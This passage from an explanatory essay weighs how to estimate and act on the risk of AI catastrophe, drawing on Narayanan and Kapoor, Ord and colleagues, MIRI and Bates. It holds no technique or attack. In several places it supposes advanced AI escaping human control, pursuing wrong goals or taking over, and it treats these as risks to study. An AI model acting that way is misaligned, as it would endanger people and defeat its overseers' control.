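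Suppose a judge marks them with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave 99 percent to the actual outcome loses about 0.01 points, while one who gave it 1 percent loses 4.6. F is the better forecaster, but the judge would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95 percent chance of seeing F score higher.

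Narayanan and Kapoor derive this figure in a note. G's habit matters only for the one event in a hundred whose true probability is below 1 percent, and even there it worsens G's score only slightly. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is on the order of 0.01 squared, or one ten-thousandth of a point per forecast, while luck makes individual scores vary by several tenths of a point. The number of forecasts needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, which gives 1 divided by 0.01 to the fourth power, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, F's advantage is even smaller, and the judge would need about a trillion forecasts.

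The number of forecasts needed is so large partly because F and G predict different events, and most of the noise therefore comes from one of them having luckier events than the other. If both predicted the same events, their scores would differ only where G applied the 1 percent floor, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events below 1 percent. Fewer forecasts would be enough to detect gross exaggeration. Suppose G gives 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. If G were right, there would be only a 5 percent chance that none happened, so seeing none happen would be good evidence against G.

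Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they say that a habit of overestimating rare risks cannot be detected empirically. Their conclusion does hold for extinction from AI, because nobody has 300 comparable events to check, and nobody could score the forecast if extinction happened. But this is the same problem as the missing reference class, so the scoring example adds less to the argument than a reader might expect from its hundred million forecasts.

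They also argue that the logarithmic score pushes estimates upwards. A forecaster who says zero and is wrong receives an infinite penalty, so a forecaster with a wide range of estimates does better to report something near the top of it. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a risk is one in a million and a 10 percent chance that it is 10 percent. Her expected score is best if she reports the average, about 1 percent, although she thinks the true figure is probably far lower. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median, here one in a million, may be closer to what we mean by her belief. But the town by the river would need the average to decide whether to build its levee. If its engineer were this unsure about a flood, the expected loss would be about 1 percent of $500 million, and the levee would be worth building.

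### Hickman on probabilities in policy

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that policymakers are better off with rough probabilities than without them. She argued that everyone makes claims about the future, and that people who refuse to use numbers use words such as "negligible" instead, which readers interpret differently. She thought this applied to Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that restrictions would probably make the danger worse, and she asked how much worse.

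Her best evidence came from the war in Ukraine. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade before 2023, and by the middle of the month its forecasters put the chance at 34 percent. They raised it to 45 percent by late January and to 70 percent on 11 February, while newspapers and politicians were contradicting one another. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasters had no obvious reference class, but anyone following their forecast could see the risk rising.

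Narayanan and Kapoor can accept most of this. They favour forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects, provided the questions are well defined, because forecasters can build a track record as results become known. The Ukraine question was similar, because it would be settled within about a year. It shows that forecasters can handle an unusual political event, but it is weak evidence that they can estimate the chance of extinction.

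Hickman also wanted numbers so that people who disagree can find out why. She imagined one person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and another who puts it at 10 percent. If AI then helped someone shut down the American power grid for a day, the first might move to one in a thousand and the second only to 10.2 percent, because the first had given such an attack a 1 percent chance and the second had expected it. The first person's numbers are inconsistent, since a 1 percent chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that even people who work with probabilities find tiny ones hard to handle, but anyone can find this mistake with one multiplication because the person gave numbers instead of just saying "negligible".

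People can also interpret the same probability differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. They thought an optimist's estimate would be about a thousand times lower.

### Does doubt also undercut their advice?

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction.

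Aryeh Englander objected in a comment under the essay that uncertainty weakens the case against restricting AI as well as the case for it. If nobody can estimate the risk, he asked, how can Narayanan and Kapoor be confident that restrictions would raise it? If they cannot, he argued, it is unclear whether governments should restrict AI or leave it alone. He liked their test for policies but wanted to add another, that a policy should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high.

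Their test is stricter than it sounds because it excludes anything that is purely insurance. A town that built only what would pay for itself without a flood would reject both the $2 million levee and the $20,000 gauge, even at a 1 percent chance of losing $500 million. It might build an embankment that also carried a useful road. For AI, the test favours measures with other benefits, such as better computer security. This makes it a good way to find the easiest measures, but since most people buy some insurance, it is a poor reason to reject all the others.

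In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they expect restrictions to backfire. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it or bans on open models. If many products depend on a few permitted models, they argue, an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in every product that uses that model, as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. Only researchers inside a few companies would have the access needed for safety work. A government that relied on these limits might also neglect other defences, and would then be badly exposed if someone leaked a model or found a cheaper way to train one.

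These mechanisms are plausible, and they make a better reply to Englander than the claim alone did. But Narayanan and Kapoor have no reference class or tested theory for weighing these mechanisms against the danger of letting powerful AI spread. By the standard of their 2024 essay, they can say that restrictions might increase the risk, but they need more evidence to say that restrictions probably would.

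Their own proposals raise a similar difficulty. They ask governments to prefer policies that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong, but they also recommend promoting competition and open models, which they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. If they are wrong about superintelligence, this policy could do great harm. To limit this risk, they ask governments to pursue the policy "cautiously" and be ready to change course, which is reasonable if the harm appears slowly.

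### Speculative risks and normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. They think AI will change society over decades, because people and organisations take that long to adapt. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that normal technologies can also be unpredictable. Chatbots' tendency to flatter users, and the delusions that some users developed, surprised most observers, while the wave of election manipulation that many expected did not come. They think this unpredictability makes AI a more serious problem for governments, which will have to adapt quickly to unforeseen effects. They therefore want governments to build resilience, society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm, whereas Cowen would go ahead with AI despite the uncertainty.

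*AI as Normal Technology* presents its scenario as the median outcome and deliberately gives no probabilities for others. This leaves a gap when the subject is catastrophe, because decisions about precaution also depend on how likely the worse outcomes are. Residents of a river town, for example, have to decide whether to build a levee even if the median year has no flood.

They try to fill the gap by distinguishing speculative risks from other risks. A risk is speculative if we do not know whether its true size is zero and further research could tell us. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it was on course to do so. A 10 percent chance of nuclear war is different, they say, because it mostly reflects events that have yet to unfold, so more observation would do little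 to resolve it. They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts disastrously against its developers' intentions, a speculative risk like the asteroid.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, disputed this distinction in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to several parts of the normal technology view. The group argues that nobody can attach a simple, objective probability to nuclear war either. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent, and two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. Unknown facts could be decisive in both cases, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AI systems will pursue goals of their own. The group concedes that AI risk is harder to put a probability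 on but thinks the difference is one of degree.

The AI Futures Project says that even if the distinction holds, it would be a mistake to set speculative risks aside. It cites Cowen's column of 3 March 2020 about two schools of thought on the coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from the spread in Wuhan. "Base-raters" expected the worst outcomes not to happen, because most things usually don't change quickly. Cowen was unsure who was right but leaned towards the worriers. The group thinks people who call AI risk speculative are repeating the base-raters' mistake. It acknowledges that some scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, but says it is asking only that people not treat great uncertainty as certainty of safety.

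A simple calculation supports the group on this point. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI could escape control, and a 30 percent chance of catastrophe if it could. The overall risk is 3 percent, which for a decision made today justifies the same precautions as a 3 percent risk that depends on chance alone. But research could change the speculative risk much more. A study showing that AI could not escape control would cut the risk from 3 percent to zero, and a study showing that it could would raise the risk to 30 percent. That makes research unusually valuable. Astronomers likewise kept watching YR4 while its risk was speculative.

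Narayanan and Kapoor want that kind of research too, so the charge that they would ignore speculative risks is only partly fair. They make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. They want governments to fund research on risks, monitor how people use AI and how it fails, tell researchers which evidence would help with decisions, and judge every AI policy partly by how much people would learn from it. They also propose joint studies by researchers with opposed views. The AI Futures Project found that many of their recommendations matched its own, including whistleblower protections and duties to report incidents, and called the pair "maybe 75% allies". Later in 2025 the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kapoor and his co-authors agreed there that AI works mostly as an ordinary tool until much stronger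 systems arrive. The two groups still disagreed about how soon that might be and what would follow.

### When a government may go further

In May 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute published Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of AI's slow effects on jobs but thought AI's dangers justified "extraordinary" regulation. They gave three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it restricts people because of harms nobody has yet demonstrated, it falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. They argued that an intervention with more of these marks needs a stronger justification, but wrote that this does not rule out precaution.

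This position is more flexible than the one in the 2024 essay. They think export controls on chips are a modest intervention about which reasonable people can disagree. Testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They still oppose broad limits on access, partly because openly available models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. They also want anyone who proposes extraordinary measures to say where those measures would stop, since a government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to keep tightening its rules.

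Supporters of this view cite earlier attempts to restrict technology. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to post any description of bomb-making online. The American government also restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the encryption controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. These examples show that governments can badly misjudge a new technology's dangers. However, nobody thought that encryption software might act on its own, as some people fear advanced AI could.

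The essay is mainly about misuse, and its test fits loss of control less well. If a terrorist uses a model to design a weapon, the model's developer is only indirectly responsible, so restricting the developer has the second mark. If a model escapes control, the developer is the party most directly responsible. A rule against training such a model would lack that mark and, by Kapoor and Narayanan's reasoning, would need less justification.

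### Automated research

The view changed most on AI that automates AI research. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that such automation might speed up technical progress without limit, but said this mattered little because AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it. They repeated the point in their guide that September, advising people not to "fret as much about the speed of capability development".

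By September 2026, Narayanan saw a danger in AI development itself. In a post about figures Anthropic had released on its own use of AI, he wrote that human control could break down under "full" recursive self-improvement, with no people in the process. He wrote that regulating this closed loop was more important and more practical than limiting computing power. He did not think full self-improvement was close, and he expected people to remain essential for the parts of research that nobody can specify as a task. He also thought that even successful self-improvement need not lead to superintelligence.

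Two months later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement. They say they take the possibility seriously because they disagree with most forecasts of it and want to test that disagreement. In their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported a similar result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Agents asked to invent a training method achieved at most 15 percent of the gains of a recent human invention that the agents had never seen.

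METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace is compatible with these failures, because AI can make human researchers much faster before it can replace them. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI's help with writing code, with substantial uncertainty. Still, the agents' poor results come from 2026 models, and Narayanan himself accepts that agents may soon overcome their current weaknesses.

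The underlying argument has changed less. Kapoor and his colleagues still expect organisations to adapt more slowly than AI improves, call resilience the most neglected defence and give no probability of extinction. They have added a specific danger to watch for and a way to look for it. A government could act on evidence of such a danger without accepting anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction.

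### A rule about belief or a rule about power

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who would restrict AI. As with Cowen, this could be a rule about belief, that people should dismiss any danger nobody has proved, or a rule about power, that the state should leave people alone until it can give them a good reason for restricting them.

Most of what they write supports the second reading. They don't object to companies using extinction forecasts, which would be odd if the forecasts deserved no belief at all. They appeal to the liberal principle that a state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". In a note, they set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because people are using high estimates to argue for restrictions. They add that low estimates would need the same scrutiny if people ever used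 them to argue for restrictions, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to use force.

In a criminal trial, for example, jurors who think a defendant is probably guilty must acquit him if they have reasonable doubt. The acquittal does not establish that he is innocent, so a neighbour who heard the evidence may still reasonably change her locks.

Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes shift from one reading to the other. They list reasons why estimates of the risk may be too high, such as that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, but leave out reasons why the estimates may be too low. That is fair when challenging someone who wants a restriction, but to show that the true risk is lower than the estimates, they would need to weigh the reasons on both sides.

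The AI Futures Project also doubts that proponents of this view apply the rule consistently. The proponents worry that AI will erode social trust and entrench discrimination, but nobody has a precise model of those harms either, and restrictions to prevent them would limit freedom for reasons that some people reject. The proponents could answer that discrimination by algorithms is already well documented. They have a weaker answer on social trust, because AI's effect on it is still largely a guess.

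A deeper difficulty is that developers may be putting other people at risk. Suppose someone wants to build a new kind of dam upstream of a town, and engineers cannot agree on whether it will hold. The owner and the residents each say that the other side must prove its case. Reasonable people can reject either the belief that the dam will hold or the belief that it will burst, so the liberal principle does not settle the matter by itself. It protects the owner if the default is the freedom to build, and the residents if the default is freedom from dangers they never accepted. Governments usually side with the residents and make owners show that a dam is safe.

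Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that engineers know how dams fail and what makes one safe. There is no agreed standard for the most advanced AI, so an official licensing it might refuse everything or approve everything. They could add that refusing to license a dam deprives residents of whatever it was meant to provide. These are good reasons to be careful about licensing, but they concern how well it would work and what people would lose, and supporters of precaution have to argue their case on the same grounds.

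The burden of proof can also vary with the restriction. A town that wanted to respect the farmers whose land a levee would take might require the expected benefit to be five times the cost. It would then build the levee once the probability of a flood reached 2 percent, instead of 0.4 percent. It still would not need to be sure of a flood, and it could require much less evidence before asking the dam's owner to publish safety test results. Kapoor and Narayanan's scale of extraordinary interventions fits this approach, and they already support making developers of high-stakes AI disclose more about their systems.

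## The view that doubt makes catastrophe impossible to dismiss

Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to estimates of extinction risk apply to low figures as well as high ones, so some people draw the opposite lesson from them. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million claims to know a great deal about a technology that nobody understands well. On this view, people who doubt their own judgement about AI should find it hard to reach an estimate near zero.

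### When a reassuring argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what a reader should make of a careful scientific report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. They worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and were writing about physics experiments, not AI. They point out that the report's authors have calculated the probability on the assumption that their own argument is sound. The reader has to allow for a mistake that nobody has noticed. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

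P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". The report supplies only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The reader must supply the chance that the argument is sound and the chance of catastrophe if it isn't.

Suppose the argument is 99.9 percent likely to be sound, and the reader would put the risk at 1 percent if it were unsound. The first product is just under one in a billion, and the second is 0.1 percent of 1 percent, or one in 100,000. The total is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound, so the total would hardly change if the report's figure were one in a trillion.

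The total now depends almost entirely on the reader's guess at the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues used 0.1 percent in their example and got just over one in a million. With a guess of one in a million, the total would be only two in a billion. They concede that this probability is the hardest term to estimate. They make a strong case against taking the report's number at face value, but a much weaker one for any particular replacement.

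Doubting an argument that puts the risk at one in a billion pushes the total risk up, because that estimate has almost no room to fall and practically any guess about the risk if the argument fails will be higher. Critics might say that doubt could move the estimate up or down, as it could with the town engineer's estimate of the flood risk, but her estimate has more room to fall.

The chance of a flaw is also easier to estimate than it sounds. Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues, whose work the paper cites, studied retractions in a large database of biomedical research. They estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals. The share of papers with flaws is higher still, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Physics may do better than medicine, but 99.9 percent is a generous estimate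 of the chance that a long and novel argument is sound.

Ord and colleagues look for flaws in three places: the background theory, the model built from it, and the calculations. An argument is sound only if all three hold up. If the theory is 99.9 percent likely to be adequate, the model 99 percent likely given the theory, and the calculations 99.9 percent likely to be correct, the argument as a whole is 98.8 percent likely to be sound. All three have failed in serious scientific work:

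- Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which also heats the Earth.
- The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
- NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

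### Two particle colliders

The paper's main test case is the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. One worry about the collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was that collisions would create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. Dar, De Rujula and colleagues answered in 1999 that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all over the universe, and that stars have survived them. They put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

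Their argument took about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the risk they calculated. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived.

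However, after correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original bound. Experts had relied on a faulty safety argument, but correcting it did not reveal a danger. The case is therefore evidence that such arguments have a fairly high chance of containing mistakes, but little evidence that disaster is likely when they do.

The worry about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was that it might create dangerous black holes. Giddings and Mangano's 2008 safety analysis gave three arguments against this danger. Several physical theories imply that any such black hole would decay at once. If it did not decay, it would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without harming it. If it could lose its charge, either it would grow too slowly to matter,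 or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails, but they still thought it insufficient. With 6.5 billion people alive, a society willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment could tolerate a risk of about 1.5 in ten million. Even if there were only a one in 10,000 chance that the analysis was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent to stay within that limit. They knew of no argument for a figure that low and wanted a broader group of experts to look for one. A physicist might sensibly reply that, even if the whole report were worthless, a black hole could destroy the planet only if several unproven ideas were all true, which is the kind of additional argument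 they were asking for.

Giddings and Mangano never published a probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a 1. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number. If the chance of a flaw in the argument were one in a trillion, and the risk given a flaw were 0.1 percent, the overall risk would still be 10²⁵ times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰. That risk would also be far too small to worry about, so a decision based on a wildly overconfident estimate can still be right.

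### Applying this to AI

Nobody has produced a calculation that puts the risk from advanced AI at one in a billion. People who dismiss the risk usually rely on broader arguments, such as Hattiangadi's claim that smarter-than-human AI is purely speculative, or Cowen's earlier one that a language model doesn't think. These arguments are less reliable than a physics paper with 30 checkable steps. Someone might be 95 percent sure that AI systems could never seize control because they have no aims of their own, but put the risk at 5 percent if that is wrong. Their overall estimate should then be at least 0.25 percent, or one in 400. This is low, but it is more than twice the flood risk at which the town's river gauge paid for itself.

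Gowers has described losing confidence in an argument like this. In a recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, Gowers mainly argued that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now thinks he offered little more than "layer-1" arguments, the objections that occur to people when they first think about a subject, before they meet the standard replies, the replies to those replies, and so on. Someone who has met only these objections cannot tell whether a well-known reply defeats their argument, so they have poor grounds for being 95 percent sure of it. The replies may still be wrong. Gowers says he is far too uncertain to press any particular view of the risk, and asks only that people who dismiss it find out what the replies are.

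Model error matters much less for people who already think the risk is substantial. Ord and colleagues note that a small chance of a flaw might change an estimate from 10 percent to 10.001 percent. Their argument can show that it is wrong to treat the risk from AI as practically zero, but it can't help anyone choose between estimates of 5 percent and 20 percent.

### Spreading belief across rival views

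People may also doubt whether they are approaching the question the right way. They could start from either of Alexander's reference classes, past inventions or earlier human species. They could also defer to AI researchers, many of whom are worried, or judge the arguments directly. These methods give very different answers, and a modest person will not be sure which is best. The natural response is to divide one's credence among them.

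Someone might have 80 percent credence in a view that puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 percent, and 20 percent credence in a view that puts it at 20 percent. The first view contributes 0.08 percentage points to their overall estimate and the second contributes 4, for a total of about 4 percent. That is about 40 times the reassuring view's figure, even though they think that view is four times as likely to be right. The total would still be 4 percent if the reassuring view implied no risk at all. To get down to 0.2 percent, they would have to cut their credence in the alarming view to about one in 200.

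This estimate is hard to argue away. An objection to one frightening scenario will lower it only a little, because no single objection is likely to defeat every reason for concern. A person could quite easily be persuaded to move from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, but getting to one in a million would require near certainty that every worrying line of thought is mistaken, and few self-described agnostics would claim that.

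Gowers reasons similarly, though he does not put percentages on his beliefs. Until recently he worried about climate change and not about AI. But he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him about AI, and that he had thought about it much less than about climate change, so he decided he should study the question. He admits that he had avoided it because he feared it might give him responsibilities he did not want. He asks whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30 percent chance of AI killing everyone within five years and made no big effort to reduce it. His reluctance shows that people can remain agnostic because it is more comfortable.

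The result depends heavily on which views a person includes and how much weight each one gets. If every view a person heard of got a weight of 20 percent, anyone could raise the estimate by announcing that doom was certain, much as counting scenarios lets people produce whatever probability they like. The weights therefore have to reflect evidence. Endorsements are evidence, but they are easy to count twice. A hundred worried researchers who all read the same three essays give much less support than a hundred who reached the conclusion separately. A hundred unworried researchers who have never looked into the question also give less support than their number suggests.

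Modesty should also apply to the effects of precautions. A proposed restriction might cut the risk from 20 percent to 15 percent if the alarming view is right, but raise it from 0.1 percent to 0.6 percent if the reassuring view is right, for instance by delaying defences against other dangers. With the same 80 and 20 percent weights, the benefit is one percentage point and the harm is 0.4, so the restriction still lowers the overall risk by 0.6 points. If it would raise the risk to 1.6 percent on the reassuring view, the harm would be 1.2 points, and a modest person would oppose it.

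### Doubt about predictions of doom

Ord and colleagues note that their formula also lowers confident predictions of disaster. Suppose an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent, but it has an even chance of being sound, and the risk is 2 percent if it is not. The total risk is then 45 percent plus 1 percent, or 46 percent, about half the original estimate. Doubt about an argument moves a very high or very low estimate towards whatever the person would believe without the argument.

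The best-known case for stopping AI development argues that catastrophe is likely, rather than that doubt makes it impossible to dismiss. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, made it in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a shorter statement that they co-wrote, argues that AI will not stop at human ability, and that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals, very likely to pursue the wrong ones, and would be lethal if its goals were wrong. It concludes that if researchers build such a system with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

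Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know something important about how AI will turn out, while people who argue from humility say only that nobody knows enough to rule out disaster. People often group them together because both want precautions, but an opponent has to answer them differently. Suppose a critic finds a serious flaw in MIRI's reasoning about AI systems' goals. Anyone who believed in a 90 percent risk because of that reasoning should lower their estimate a great deal. For the person with 20 percent credence in an alarming view, the same discovery might halve that credence and cut the overall estimate from 4 percent to 2 percent. But evidence that AI is controllable should weigh heavily with both.

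MIRI's supporters might object that the example's 2 percent is much too low for the risk if their argument fails, because humanity could lose control in ways they have not described. Raising that figure to 40 percent would raise the total from 46 percent to 65 percent. They might also say that their argument is much more than 50 percent likely to be sound. Both replies are legitimate, but they need evidence about AI, and pointing out how little anyone knows is not enough to reach 90 percent.

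The two positions also lead to different policies. Bensinger and colleagues call for a "sufficiently aggressive policy response". The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in *a reply to macaskill on if anyone builds it everyone dies*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at something like 1 to 40 percent. He favours doing many things that each help a bit, including measures to slow the fastest phase of AI development, and notes that a lot of them are easy. The town's best choice depends heavily on the estimate. It should move to higher ground if the chance of flood is 46 percent, build the levee and stay if it is 4 percent, and not even buy the river gauge if it is one in 100,000. A one in 100,000 chance of losing eight billion people is much graver, since it amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, but it still would not justify every measure that a 46 percent chance would.

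A person can hold a confident private view and still report a more modest estimate. Bensinger and colleagues quote two statements by Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer. In one, he says he would tell governments that 10 percent is a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. In the other, he says he actually thinks the risk is more than 50 percent. Modesty about one's own judgment can produce a gap like this, whatever Hinton's reasons were. Someone whose own estimate is 50 percent, but who gives four-fifths of the weight to colleagues who say 1 percent, will end up at about 11 percent.

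In September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that such a number sounds scientific although no data support it. She is right that the figure is not a measurement, but discounting it does not make the risk negligible. A reader who sees only a one in ten chance that the estimate is about right, and otherwise puts the risk at 0.1 percent, arrives at an overall risk of about 1.1 percent. To get down to one in a million, the reader would have to be about 99.999 percent sure that the estimate was worthless and also be nearly certain of some other argument for safety.

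### Why most plausible worlds could be safe

The health economist Alex Bates raises a technical objection in *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay for a competition in which a charitable fund invited people to change its mind about AI. The fund's central estimate of the chance of catastrophe, once people had invented human-level AI, was 15 percent, whereas Bates's headline figure is 1.6 percent. He got it by taking uncertainty about the estimates more seriously than other forecasters had, so his essay looks like a case where accounting for uncertainty lowers the estimated risk.

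Bates started from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires six things to happen. For example, people must have strong incentives to build powerful AI systems that plan and pursue goals, and it must be hard to make those systems safe. Multiplying the probabilities of the six steps, each given the earlier ones, gives the overall risk. Bates asked 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk for their probability at each step. A computer then picked one person's answer at random, separately for each step, and multiplied the six answers. It repeated this 5,000 times, and each result stands for one possible world with its own level of risk. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, two of whom also wrote *Probing the Improbable*, had used the same method to explain why humanity has not met any aliens.

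In about half of the simulated worlds the risk was below 3 percent, and in about 5 percent of them it was 50 percent or more. So many results were low because the risk is the product of the probabilities of the steps, and one very low probability keeps the product low however high the others are. For example, if four steps have a probability of 60 percent each and a fifth has 10 percent, the risk is about 1 percent even if the sixth step is certain.

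A model with two steps shows the effect more clearly. Each step has a probability of either 99 percent or 1 percent, nobody knows which, and the two steps are unrelated, so there are four equally likely worlds.

| First step | Second step | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% |

In three of the four worlds, the risk is about 1 percent or less. The median risk is also about 1 percent, but the mean is 25 percent. So it could be true both that we probably live in a safe world and that there is a one in four chance of catastrophe.

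### Which average a decision needs

Bates's 1.6 percent is a geometric mean. The geometric mean of two values is the square root of their product. For risks of 0.1 percent and 10 percent, it is 1 percent, which is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher, while the ordinary (arithmetic) mean is about 5 percent. Bates took the mean of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) rather than the probabilities, but this makes little difference when the probabilities are small.

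Someone who must act before finding out which world is real needs the arithmetic mean. If 1,000 civilisations were each in the position that the table describes, with 250 in each row, about 245 in the first row would be destroyed, along with two or three in each of the next two rows and almost certainly none in the last. The total is 250, as the mean of 25 percent implies. The safe worlds lower the mean, but they don't undo the losses in the dangerous ones. An insurer who used the median would expect only ten losses and go bankrupt.

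Bates's simulation did not make the arithmetic mean low. He got 18.7 percent from the survey answers without their uncertainty, and he says that a simple average of the simulated risks is perhaps around 15 percent. In the two-step example, too, averaging each step first gives 50 percent for both, and multiplying these gives the same 25 percent. If the steps are independent, uncertainty about them makes the risk differ between possible worlds but does not change its mean. By this standard, anyone deciding now whether to take precautions against AI needs a figure near 15 percent.

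A geometric mean can still be useful for combining several people's estimates of the same event, and forecasters often use it this way. If everyone is estimating one quantity and errs by some multiple, high or low, the geometric mean lets the errors cancel. If Bates's survey answers are noisy estimates of a single true probability, then his 1.6 percent may be a fair summary of what the group believes. But if each answer is a separate hypothesis that might be correct, a decision-maker has to weigh them all and use the arithmetic mean. Bates speaks of possible worlds with different levels of risk, which fits the second interpretation better.

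Geometric means also give a lot of weight to anyone who is very sure that nothing will happen. A single answer of zero makes the result zero, whatever the other answers are. Bates had to change every answer of 0 percent to 1 percent and every 100 percent to 99 percent before he could calculate odds. Different substitutes would have given a somewhat different headline figure.

He acknowledges other weaknesses. The method breaks down if the steps are related, and they probably are. The same fact about AI might make systems both harder to align and harder to contain. If the two steps in the table were always both likely or both unlikely, there would be only two worlds, with risks of 98 percent and 0.01 percent, and the mean would rise from 25 to 49 percent. The model also covers only one AI system, but people who contain one dangerous system may have to contain the next. The 42 forum readers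 are a small, self-selected group, so the exercise shows more about the structure of their beliefs than about AI.

Bates never concludes that people can ignore the danger. He says that if a doctor told him donating bone marrow to save a stranger carried a 1.6 percent chance of killing him, he would think very hard before agreeing. He recommends spending much more on finding out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world, and preparing a separate strategy for each. This advice follows from his results, because one discovery could show that expensive precautions are wasteful or that they are urgently needed. He gives particular weight to whether people could contain a misbehaving AI, because the answer would best distinguish low-risk worlds from high-risk ones.

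### Whether this makes every fear serious

Critics object that if a small chance of error is enough reason not to dismiss a catastrophe, the same reasoning applies to every wild story. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. A person who took every such possibility seriously would never do anything, or would obey whoever made the most frightening threat. Philosophers call the second problem Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's wager on the existence of God.

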